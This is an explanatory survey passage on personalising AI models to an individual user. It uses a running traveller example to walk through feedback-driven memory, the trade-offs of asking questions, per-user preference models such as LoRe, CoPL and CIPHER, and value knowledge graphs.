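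That mistake would confuse a difference in circumstances with preference drift, a change over time in what the user wants. Mara still prefers trains for work. In one of its prompts, PAHF has a model judge whether a message signals a change from an earlier preference. The prompt lists "changed my mind about" as a sign of change, and the model is instructed to answer no if the user has only added a condition, such as liking something when tired. This works when people word their corrections clearly, but if Mara writes only "Book the plane", she could mean that her preference has changed or that it doesn't apply in these circumstances.

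### How fast errors accumulate

Liang and colleagues also analysed how many mistakes an agent makes with and without each kind of feedback. Their results use these symbols:

- T is the number of tasks.
- K is the largest number of times the user's preferences change during those tasks.
- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess from what the agent knows has at least some fixed probability of being wrong.
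- k is the number of questions the agent may ask before each ambiguous task.
- m is the number of possible answers to each question.
- R is the regret, meaning the number of errors beyond those of an ideal agent that always knows the user's preferences. The ideal agent makes none, so R is simply the number of errors.

The first result is that an agent without post-action feedback makes expected errors that grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks, T, once preferences can change. The proof considers two possible actions and a single change at a random time. The agent can't tell when the change happens, so its best strategy is to take the old action for the first half of the tasks and the new one for the second half. On average, it is wrong on about a quarter of them. An agent that gets feedback and updates its memory after the first error following each change makes at most K errors,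 where K is the number of changes.

In the second result, the expected errors of an agent that never asks questions grow at least in proportion to γT, the number of ambiguous tasks. An agent that asks k suitable questions before each ambiguous task makes at most on the order of γT·m^(−k) errors on those tasks, because each question divides the remaining probability of error by m.

Together, the two results give the bound for an agent with both kinds of feedback:

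expected R = O(K + γT·m^(−k))

Take 100 tasks, of which 30% are ambiguous, with three possible answers to each question and two changes of preference. With one question per ambiguous task, the expression inside the brackets is

2 + 0.3 × 100 × 3^(−1) = 2 + 10 = 12

and with two questions it is

2 + 0.3 × 100 × 3^(−2) = 2 + 3.33 ≈ 5.3

The O notation describes how errors grow and omits constant multipliers, so 12 and 5.3 are not forecasts of the number of errors. The actual numbers could be several times larger.

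The formula is more useful for comparing the two cases. It gives 32 with no questions. The first 30 questions lower that by 20, or one unit of error for every one and a half questions. The next 30 lower it by only about 6.7, or one unit for every four and a half questions. Regret measures errors but not the effort of answering, so by this formula another question is always worth asking, even if Mara would rather put up with the occasional mistake.

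### Questions and corrections that fall short

The theorem assumes "balanced" questions, meaning that whatever the user answers, the probability that the agent is still wrong must fall to at most 1/m of its previous value. Even a question that divides the possibilities equally can fail this test. Suppose Mara wants one of nine equally likely itineraries, which combine three means of transport with three departure times. A question about transport leaves three itineraries. If the assistant then guesses, it is wrong two times in three, whereas the formula allows one in three. It would need a second question, about departure times, to identify the right itinerary. The assumption fits a choice among three drinks, where one answer is enough, much better than it fits a trip.

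The theorem also assumes that answers are truthful and free of mistakes. But Mara might honestly say she is happy with the coach because she doesn't know about the 3 a.m. change.

Corrections must arrive straight after the first error and contain enough information to identify the right action. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents built around program code, describes the feedback that personalised agents receive as "often sparse, delayed, and ambiguous". If Mara notices a problem only after five more bookings of the same kind, one change of preference can cause six errors instead of one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

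The first result also has a difficulty, because its proof treats every task as unambiguous, so the agent never asks anything. An agent that expected the user's preferences to change at some random time would be quite unsure of them by the middle of the sequence, and those tasks would then be ambiguous by the paper's own definition. The result is better read as a warning about agents that trust their memory too much. Besides relying on corrections, Mara's assistant could ask every few months whether she still prefers trains for work. Most of those questions would be unnecessary, but a few would catch a change before it led to a wrong booking.

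### The four-phase experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the framework with simulated users in four phases. In the first, each agent started with an empty memory and worked through a set of tasks several times with feedback. In the second, it faced new tasks without feedback, so it had to rely on what it had stored. In the third, the researchers changed every user's preferences and returned to the tasks from the first phase, where the old notes now led to wrong choices. The fourth phase tested the revised memory on new tasks, again without feedback.

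In the household tasks, a robot fetched or put away objects for 40 simulated users, with 30 tasks per user in each phase. Preferences depended on circumstances. One user usually drank black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy, and after the change wanted an energy drink instead. In the shopping tasks, the agent chose one of three products or bought nothing, with 20 simulated users and 45 tasks per user in each phase. A product was acceptable only if all its features suited the user, and the researchers designed wrong options that failed on a single feature.

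They compared four agents, all running on GPT-4o in the main experiment. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each completed correctly.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after the change | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory with questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory with corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
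| Memory with both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The article's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as the household scores after the change, but its main table and an appendix table both list them as the scores before it.

The question-only agent's low household score after the change reflects the failure described earlier, in which the agent trusts an outdated note and so doesn't ask. In one of the paper's examples, a user called Avery switches from herbal tea to coffee. The agent finds its old note about tea, sees no ambiguity and brings tea. Without a correction, it has no reason to doubt the note the next time, whereas an agent that receives corrections learns from its first mistake.

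Comparisons of scores before and after the preference change need care. The agent without memory gained 12.5 points on the household tasks although it had learned nothing, so the new preferences were probably easier to guess. In shopping, the question-only agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0% after the change, for unclear reasons. An agent with outdated notes might find fault with every product and buy nothing, which would count as correct whenever no product suited the user.

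The evidence in the table is much stronger for corrections than for questions. After the change, the agent with both kinds of feedback scored 0.5 points higher than the one with corrections alone in the household tasks, where each score has a reported margin of 1.2 to 1.3 points, and 3.4 points higher in shopping. The team repeated the experiment with other agent models, simulated users and storage systems, and the gap ranged from 0.5 to 4.9 points. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model made a larger difference in the household tasks, raising the final score with both kinds of feedback from 68.8% to 78.8%, but it slightly lowered the shopping score.

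Questions help mainly while the agent is still learning. The final tests don't measure this benefit, so the researchers averaged the error rate over all the rounds so far. Suppose one agent errs on 60%, 30% and 30% of tasks in three successive rounds, and another errs on 40%, 30% and 30%. Both end at 30%, but the first averages 40% and the second about 33%. In the experiment, the agent with both kinds of feedback generally had the lowest average. For Mara, that would mean fewer wrong tickets in the first few months. The extra effort required is harder to estimate, because the researchers counted a task once whether the user answered a question, made a correction or did both.

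### Feedback from real people

PAHF's simulated users always responded when the agent made a mistake in a learning phase, but real people often don't. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers read a sample themselves and found that most of the messages without feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

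Liu, Zhang and Choi seem to contradict this. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. But they counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback, and 75 of the conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. Both teams found that praise was rare.

Agents adapt more slowly when users rarely correct them. PAHF's formula allows one error per change of preference because the user corrects the first one. If Mara corrected only one error in five, the assistant would make five errors on average before it received a correction, so two changes would lead to about ten errors instead of two. These datasets can't show whether she would correct errors that rarely, since the people in them were chatting and had not delegated a purchase. She might correct more often than they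 did, because a wrong ticket is more likely to provoke a complaint than a dull paragraph.

Feedback can also be wrong, or the agent can miss it. Peng and colleagues found users complaining when a chatbot had correctly refused a request, and people sometimes praise replies that don't serve them. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only about 36% of the messages marked as feedback. PAHF relies on a similar judgment when it decides whether a message is worth storing, although its task is easier because the message comes straight after a question or an action.

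### When a question is worth asking

If corrections are unreliable, more depends on asking the right questions beforehand. A question is worth asking when the expected saving from fewer errors exceeds the cost of the interruption:

(p₀ − p₁) × C > c

Here p₀ is the probability of error if the agent doesn't ask, p₁ is the probability if it does, C is the loss from an error and c is the loss from asking the question. Suppose a wrong flight would take Mara an hour to fix, and a two-minute question would reduce the probability of error from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected saving is 12 minutes, which is more than the question takes, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong seat would take her only five minutes to fix, the same reduction saves one minute, so the assistant should choose without asking.

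The agent has to estimate p₀ itself, and an outdated note can make that estimate far too low. If the true probability of a wrong flight is 0.3 but the agent estimates 0.02, it expects asking to save at most 1.2 minutes, so it won't ask.

Accurate but incomplete notes can have a similar effect. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five language models 30 requests for advice from ten invented people. For each request, the researchers had listed personal facts that a good answer should use or ask about. Without any information about the person, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned an average of 2.55 relevant things it didn't know. With a short summary of the person in its prompt, it mentioned 2.18, and the other four models also mentioned fewer. The models also invented facts more often with the summary, in 3.7% to 11.7% of answers, compared with 1% or less without it.

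Litvak and Liu's remedy was to give the model a list of categories, such as health, deadlines, dependants and past attempts, with every gap marked "unknown". For Mara's father, the list might include a bad hip and mark his ability to manage stairs as unknown. Adding the list to the summary raised Claude Sonnet 4's count to 4.24 and reduced invented facts to between 1.7% and 4.0% across the five models. The count rose partly because the list shows the model where the gaps are. The usefulness of Claude Sonnet 4's advice is more informative. With the list, it rose from 3.57 to 3.67 on a five-point scale once the model's questions were answered, while with the summary alone it fell from 3.72 to 3.61. Those differences are small, and another language model did the scoring.

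Asking the user also has to make errors less likely, and poor questions may not. In *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), 21 models could ask a simulated user up to five questions before solving a problem and explaining the answer. The users differed in, for example, how much technical language they wanted. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the answers fitted the user's preferences less well than answers the model gave without trying to personalise them.

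The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. However, when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more improved the fit on social reasoning tasks but worsened it on mathematics and science. Telling an agent to ask more questions is therefore unlikely to be enough. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions.

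The burden of an interruption, c, differs between people and situations. Mara may be glad of a question about her father's journey and annoyed by one about a routine work trip. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats such wishes as preferences that an agent has to learn. Its four simulated users are based on television characters, and each has 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, including how much it should do on its own. In about a third of cases, a user wanted different behaviour at work and in private life. The users never stated their preferences but revealed them through their reactions over 99 sessions. Five of each user's preferences changed during those sessions.

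Agents that retrieved notes from memory did no better at choosing the preferred behaviour than agents with no memory. Agents that kept their notes in files did better, but they also applied preferences from one part of the user's life to the other. Even when the right preference was available, the agents often reverted to their default behaviour.

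## Learning one person's preferences from little data

Mara's assistant may store every correction, answer and booking she gives it and still be unable to choose for her in a new situation. Her records show six work trips by train, but the options for her next trip may be a ferry, a night bus and a flight with a long stop, which she has never compared. The assistant needs a preference model, which predicts the option she would choose. This can be a scoring function, a set of written rules, or a text summary that a language model reads before it decides.

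### Predicting choices the user has not made

Developers test a preference model on choices it wasn't fitted to, because even a log of Mara's past feedback could reproduce the choices she has already made. They hide some of a user's choices, fit the model to the rest, and count how often it gives the higher score to the option the user picked. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *LoRe* on "seen" users, who had supplied other choices during training, and "unseen" users, who supplied a few choices only after training, as Mara would when she starts using the assistant.

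Most people supply very few comparisons between replies. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark built from real users' choices in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, and PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 models. The researchers kept only users with at least five comparisons, and then only questions on which tastes plausibly differ. Of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users, 131 remained, with a median of seven comparisons each. The median for PRISM was 22.

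### The Bradley–Terry formula and personal weights

Most preference models that give scores rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

This is the log-odds relation from the first section, solved for the probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

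Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores two replies to one prompt at 101 and 100, and two replies to another prompt at 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, yet it scores the rejected reply in the first pair far above the preferred reply in the second. The assistant therefore can't learn from Mara's choices between two trips whether the better one is good enough to book, unless she can also choose to book neither.

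To make the score personal, developers can split it into two parts:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features of the reply y to the prompt x, such as how direct or warm it is, and w_u is a list of weights for user u. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The features are the same for every user, so thousands of people's choices can help train them, and Mara's few choices only have to determine her weights.

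Suppose the assistant drafts two answers to a cousin's invitation. Draft A scores 1 higher than draft B on directness and 0.5 lower on warmth. Mara's current weights are 0.8 for directness and 1.2 for warmth, so A leads by

0.8 × 1 + 1.2 × (−0.5) = 0.2

and the model gives A a probability of about 0.55. Mara chooses B. The model now changes her weights in the direction that makes her choice more probable. With a gradient step of size 1, it subtracts the feature difference multiplied by the probability it had given to A:

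w = (0.8, 1.2) − 0.55 × (1, −0.5) ≈ (0.25, 1.47)

The new weights lower the probability that she would choose A to about 0.38. If the model had initially given A only a 5% chance, the weights would have moved less than a tenth as far, because the model would already have predicted her choice.

One choice has cut the weight on directness by more than two thirds, which is too much if Mara picked B only because it got the date right. Developers can make smaller updates or penalise weights that are far from a typical user's. Even then, the update lowers one weight and raises the other, although Mara may have cared about only one of the two features.

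### Shared features and hidden user variables

LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, learns its features from data instead of having people name them in advance. It starts from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and reply into 4,096 numbers. A handful of choices is too little data to fit 4,096 weights per person, so LoRe learns to compress these numbers into a few basic scores while it fits each training user's weights on those scores. For a new user, it keeps this compression fixed and fits only the weights. Unlike the weights in the worked example, these can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each user's preferences are modeled as a weighted average of the basic scores.

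The blend can be very simple. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of scoring function, with only two basic scores for three of their four datasets. The two weights add up to 1, so a single number describes each user. A few choices can determine that number, but it can't show how Mara ranks her family, the climate and money. The basic scores also have no names, so she couldn't look at her weights and object to them.

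LoRe predicts real users' choices well, given how little data it has on each one. In PRISM, 643 new users supplied fewer than four examples each on average, and LoRe predicted 71.0% of their other choices, compared with 61.0% for one model fitted to everybody. For simulated users, whose choices follow a formula, LoRe predicted 93.3% with nine examples each.

An earlier approach estimates a hidden variable for each user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder, a network that takes several of one person's choices and returns a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. These numbers represent how the person's preferences differ from other people's, and the reward model takes them as an extra input. Training favours distributions that predict the person's choices but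 penalises them for moving away from a common starting point. The method needs several choices from each of many people. The encoder can then process a new user's choices without further training, and a wide distribution suggests that the estimate is still uncertain.

Poddar and colleagues report that their method improves on existing ones by 10 to 25% on language tasks with conflicting preferences. But when Bose and colleagues ran it on PRISM, it correctly predicted 58.2% of new users' choices, fewer than the model fitted to all users. Giving it more examples barely changed its predictions. Bose and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, but a second group also found that it did poorly where users disagree.

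### Learning from similar users

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique from shopping and film recommendations. If two people liked many of the same things, the choices of one help to predict those of the other. But when each person has made only a few choices, two people have rarely judged the same replies. CoPL therefore builds a network that links each user to the replies they preferred and rejected. Information passes along these links in several steps, so CoPL can treat two users as similar even if they have judged none of the same replies, through a third user who has judged some of the same replies as each of them.

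CoPL describes a new user by averaging the descriptions of existing users who liked some of the same replies. It gives more weight to those whose predicted preferences better match the new user's choices. Suppose Mara has made three choices, and the model predicts that one existing user would make the same choices with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and a second with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying each user's probabilities gives 0.504 for the first and 0.12 for the second. In the simplest version of the formula, the first user receives 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.12), or about 81% of the weight, and the second receives the other 19%.

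Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users, split into two or four groups that each judged replies by a different standard, such as honesty or helpfulness. With four groups and 16 choices from each new user, CoPL correctly predicted 61.6% of the new users' other choices, compared with 55.7% for a single shared model. A model given each user's group reached only 61.3%, so the small language model that all of these methods use probably limited the scores.

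Their most useful result separates questions on which two groups agree from those on which they disagree. The shared model was right 74.5% of the time when the groups agreed and 49.9% when they disagreed, no better than chance. Variational preference learning did about the same, at 72.7% and 50.3%. A model can thus score above 60% overall without learning anything about how users' preferences differ.

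CoPL performed nearly as well as the model with group labels on the disputed questions, but the test suited it because all members of a group had the same priorities and everyone chose from one pool of about 26,000 pairs. Nobody else will judge a draft booking for Mara and her father, so an assistant using CoPL would first have to describe the options in terms that also apply to other people's trips.

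### Preferences written as text

A preference model can also consist of sentences. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version for writing assistants. Its framework, PRELUDE, treats each edit as evidence of an unstated preference and measures success by how much the user has to edit over time. The paper also introduces CIPHER, an algorithm for learning these preferences.

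1. It finds the past documents most similar to the current one and retrieves the preference it inferred for each.
2. A language model condenses these into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing", and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft. The cost is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the user inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the edits are larger than a set threshold, the language model writes a preference that would explain them, and CIPHER stores it with the document. If they are small, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

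Without the last rule, a model that has to explain why a user changed nothing would tend to infer that the user has no preferences. But the rule also treats a lack of edits as approval. If Mara sends a stiff email unchanged because she is in a hurry, CIPHER records stiffness as her preference.

CIPHER needs no training and no data from other users, and adds at most three language-model calls per document. Gao and colleagues tested it for 200 rounds on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user's preferences included bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a casual tone for reviews of a colleague's paper, and CIPHER wasn't given the document type. Its drafts needed less editing than the baselines' drafts, and its descriptions resembled the hidden preferences. The simulated user edited every draft that missed those preferences,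 so the experiment doesn't show how well CIPHER works for someone who often leaves such drafts unedited. PAHF's notes, described in the previous section, apply the same basic idea but use questions and corrections instead of edits.

More recent work uses text to score options as well as to write drafts. The model in *P-GenRM* (2026) writes out an analysis of the user's preferences before scoring a reply. It needs three of the user's past choices, and it is slower than a model that returns only a number.

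### Comparisons on real people's choices

Data on real people's choices is scarce partly because public datasets rarely record who made each choice. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset in which the same person scores several replies to one prompt and also completes a survey of their preferences. At least one release of Chatbot Arena data has lasting user identities, since other researchers have grouped its choices by user, although *PEARL* states that Chatbot Arena has none.

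Xu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, giving the methods the same choices from the same users. Besides LoRe, they tested MRM, which learns starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new person, and their own method, PerSPL. PerSPL scores replies that the user has never judged, then trains again, treating its confident predictions as the user's own choices. This requires comparing replies to different prompts, so PerSPL pushes the average score of each pair towards zero to remove the arbitrary offset described earlier. The predicted choices raised accuracy for seen users by 0.5 to 1.8 points with this step, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without it.

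The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly. The PRISM figures come from Bose and colleagues, and the others come from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | PRISM: 643 new users, about 4 examples each | Reddit summaries: 20 new users, 50 choices each | Chatbot Arena: 19 new users, 12 choices each |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 57.3 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
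| One model fitted to everybody | 61.0 | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| MRM | Not tested | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | Not tested | 70.1 | 81.0 |

Personal data raised scores by about 10 points on PRISM and by 4 to 6 on the Reddit summaries. In Chatbot Arena, LoRe and MRM did about as well as the shared model. PerSPL did better, but its score varied by 2.4 points between runs and only 19 people were involved. The Reddit summaries were of other people's posts, and the judges were paid workers who each made thousands of comparisons, so their tastes may be a poor guide to how someone delegates her own affairs. Xu and colleagues also tested variational preference learning, but with a much smaller language model, so its low scores are hard to interpret.

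Using a larger general model does not replace personal data. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 7 billion parameters predicted personal preferences better than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas. On questions about society and culture, the smaller model's accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 67.1% for the larger one.

A model that can predict a person's choices may not give responses that person likes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, two of them trained on the participants' earlier ratings. The first was fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together. The second also had ten vectors trained for each person and placed ahead of that person's prompts. The third received a written description of the person in its prompt, and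 the fourth was the original model. Participants didn't know which version was which.

When participants saw one reply from each model, they picked the personal model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the personal model 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like. The prompted models did worse mostly because they wrote shorter replies, so their result is weaker evidence against written descriptions than it seems.

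The small gain from personalisation may also reflect how inconsistent people are. Kirk and colleagues had each participant rate and rank the four models after every conversation. The two orderings agreed on about 79% of pairs, assuming no ties, and on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. A preference model can't be expected to predict people much better than they predict themselves, so LoRe's 71% on PRISM may be closer to the best achievable score than it looks, although the two tests used different conversations.

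When GPT-4o was prompted to play each participant, using that person's profile and actual conversations, it picked their favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Across all participants, it ranked the models in broadly the right order but swapped the top two. A simulated user like the one Gao and colleagues used may therefore be adequate for testing whether a method works on average, but it is poor evidence that the method can learn what a particular person wants.

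### A user with no history

On her first day, Mara has made no choices, so LoRe has no data to fit. CIPHER starts with an empty description, so it behaves like an ordinary assistant. The personal model in *PRISM-X* was designed with a default for new users, a generic set of vectors learned from all users at once.

*PRISM-X* gives little support to the first section's suggestion that group membership might be a good first guess at a person's preferences. Models that received only demographic details, such as the participant's age, gender and employment status, got an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for models that also had a summary of the person's past conversations and stated preferences, and 65 for the personal model. Shorter replies probably explain part of this gap as well.

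The assistant can instead build a profile while it talks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, trained a small model called PersonalAgent to do this. It reads each new message with the current profile, rather than the whole conversation, and adds whatever the message reveals. The profile has 11 categories and more than 300 subcategories. Reinforcement learning rewards additions that are complete, informative, consistent and free of made-up details. When a request arrives, PersonalAgent works out which preferences it needs, checks the profile for them and asks the user about any that are missing. If Mara has mentioned her father's hip but never her budget, it should ask about the budget.

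To test this, the team assembled 3,820 conversations that reveal something about the user but too little to answer the final request well. PersonalAgent scored 68.4%, compared with 34.7% for the same model without training and 54.2% for the best alternative. It scored 87.5% when the conversations contained the necessary information, so noticing what is missing remains harder than remembering what the user said. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and PersonalAgent had trained on other conversations from the same collection, which may have given it an advantage over methods that used only prompts.

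Such methods need many conversations for training, and few real ones are public. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, generate synthetic conversations with one language model as the user, another as the assistant and a third that adds typing errors and other noise. Part of each user's character stays hidden, as in real life. They then train a model to infer a profile from the conversation and rewrite the user's next request to fit it. This works even if the assistant runs on a model that only its developer can modify. Their training data counts a user who sends no follow-up as satisfied. That may be true of the simulated users, but it's a risky assumption about real ones, as the previous section showed.

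Users may also object to being profiled without being asked. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated methods that rely on their explicit judgments 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that draw conclusions from their behaviour or background 53. Learning from chat history scored in between; people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. For Mara's first week, asking her to make a few direct choices, perhaps in a quiz like the one in *Choice Vectors*, seems quicker and more welcome than inferring her preferences without asking.

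### When two values explain the same choices

Everything so far assumes that enough choices will eventually reveal what Mara cares about. Her six train journeys show why this can fail. She may have taken the train for the sake of the climate, or because a train gives her four hours at a table to work, which belongs under achievement on Schwartz's list. Suppose that on every trip the train scored 1 higher than the flight on both counts. Its lead is then

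w_climate × 1 + w_work × 1

Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all give the train a lead of 2, so all three pairs predict that she takes it with a probability of 88%. Even six thousand such trips would fit them equally well, because the choices determine only the sum of the two weights.

The model's final weights depend on its starting weights, because each update adds the same amount to both and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the model starts with an average user's weights of 0.2 for climate and 0.8 for work, it will always weight work 0.6 higher than climate for Mara, however many trains she takes. That difference comes from other users, not from her choices. Testing the model on hidden choices would not reveal the mistake, since it would predict further work trips very well. The mistake would show only in a different setting, such as the wedding, where she has no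 work to do and the second explanation gives no reason to prefer the train.

Real data contain the same ambiguity. In *PRISM-X*, the fine-tuned models wrote longer replies, and every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that a participant chose it by 1.57. Participants may therefore have preferred the length of those replies rather than their content. Kirk and colleagues could partly separate the two effects because some long replies came from the original model and some short ones from the fine-tuned models. After they accounted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, while the personal model kept a significant one. If the fine-tuned models' replies had always been longer by the same amount, no analysis could have separated the two effects.

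*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) presents a training method that leaves almost no correlation between a model's scores and the length, tone or sycophancy of a reply. Ruling out these features in advance is sensible for a general model, but it would discard a real preference of someone who wants long, warm replies.

Another ordinary work trip would not show which value explains Mara's choices, so the assistant could ask her about a choice in which the two values conflict. For example, it could ask whether she would rather stand on a crowded train, where she can't work, or take a flight with two quiet hours in a lounge. Here the train scores 1 higher on climate and 1 lower on work. The model gives an 88% chance that she picks the train if only the climate matters to her, and a 12% chance if only work matters. Her answer favours one explanation over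 the other by about 7 to 1, and two such answers that agree favour it by about 55 to 1.

The wording of the question matters a great deal when data are scarce. If the two explanations had predicted 60% and 40%, the assistant would need about 37 answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, compared with about two here. Poddar and colleagues automate the choice of question with a model that uses its uncertainty about the user to decide which comparison to show next. In simulated tasks, the model adapted to a user with significantly fewer questions.

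No method of this kind can find a value that its features leave out. If Mara is afraid of flying, her answers to questions about climate and work will form a confusing pattern and never reveal the reason. Asking her why she takes the train could reveal it, although she might say it's for the climate because that sounds better than fear. Text-based models have the same problem, but it is harder to see. CIPHER asks a language model for the one preference that best explains an edit and stores only that, so it loses the other explanations. A more careful agent would record that Mara takes trains for work, list the possible reasons, and not settle on one until she makes a choice that distinguishes between them.

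## Storing values as structured knowledge

If an assistant isn't sure why its user, Mara, takes trains for work, it has to store both possible reasons, for example in a note: "Mara takes trains for work, perhaps for the climate, perhaps because she can work on board." When she later settles the question, a language model has to find the note, work out which reason to remove and rewrite the sentence. Structured storage splits the note into parts that a program can find and change separately.

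### What structure adds to a list of notes

The usual structure is a knowledge graph, in which labelled links join items, as in *Choice Vectors*. Its smallest unit is a triple, such as (Mara's father, has, bad hip). Each item has a type, such as person or event. Designers can attach details to a link, including its priority, the condition under which it holds, the period when it was true and its source. Plain notes can hold the same information, but a graph lets a program find every link that has expired or rests on a guess without interpreting sentences.

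Part of Mara's graph might look like this:

| Item | Link | Item | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | values | family comfort | Rank 1; quiz, January |
| Mara | values | the climate | Rank 2; quiz, January |
| Mara | values | saving money | Rank 3; quiz, January |
| The climate | outranks | family comfort | Only for journeys under four hours; her message, June |
| Mara's father | has | bad hip | Since May; her message |
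| Bad hip | requires | step-free route | Since May; her message |
| Mara's father | manages | stairs | Ended in May; an old email |
| Mara | takes | trains for work | Six bookings |
| Trains for work | may express | the climate | Unconfirmed |
| Trains for work | may express | time to work | Unconfirmed |

Suppose Mara writes, "Get Dad and me to Aunt Ruth's on Saturday," and the assistant finds a three-hour train and a one-hour flight. It can use the graph as follows.

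1. It matches the request to two items, Mara and her father.
2. It follows the links from her father. It ignores the one about stairs, which ended in May, and keeps the bad hip.
3. It follows the link from the hip to step-free routes.
4. It follows the links from Mara to her values. Her general ranking puts family comfort first, which favours the flight. But the train takes less than four hours, so the conditional link applies and the climate comes first.
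5. It turns these links into text for the language model: "On journeys under four hours, Mara puts the climate before family comfort. Her father has a bad hip and needs a step-free route."

The nine-hour train to the wedding doesn't meet the condition, so family comfort comes first again. With only ten links, the assistant could skip the search and paste the whole table into the prompt. It needs to search only when the store is too large to fit.

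### Facts, values and rules

Mara's graph mixes facts about her life with her values, and the two need different kinds of checking. A doctor could confirm that her father has a bad hip, but only Mara can confirm that she puts the climate before saving money. She may have to think about it first.

A hard rule excludes actions instead of weighing them. "Never spend more than €500 without asking" should hold no matter how comfortable the flight is. If the assistant stored this limit as a value, enough comfort could outweigh it. If it stored Mara's care for the climate as the rule "never fly", it couldn't book the flight to the wedding even when her father needed it.

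### Moral graphs

A moral graph records many people's judgments about which values are wiser. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed it as a target for training models that serve the public. The paper defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that is open and intimate, but only intimacy reflects a value.

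The team recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They used GPT-4 to interview the participants about how a chatbot should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and to turn the answers into "values cards", which list what a person pays attention to when choosing. Participants then read GPT-4-generated stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two cards and labelled the link with the context. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 links.

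PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, determined the winning card for a context. It also counts indirect support, so if people judge card A wiser than card B, and card D wiser than card A, the support for A also counts towards D.

About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and his co-authors acknowledge that this introduces the model's biases.

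The links in a moral graph record which values a sample of Americans considered wiser, and Mara may disagree with them. The cards would be more useful to her. A card for "family comfort" could list seats where her father can stretch his leg and changes he can make without rushing, so the agent knows what to look for. Cards may also apply to situations other than the one they were written for. Participants picked cards written for their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but cards vague enough to suit any situation would produce the same result.

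### Building, searching and updating a graph

Users won't enter such a graph by hand, so the agent has to build it from conversation. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) describes one method, in which GPT-4o-mini lists the items and links in each message. The nine item types include person, event, preference and goal, but there is no type for values. A program rejects malformed lists, then checks whether each new item matches an existing one, first by type and title and then by similarity of meaning.

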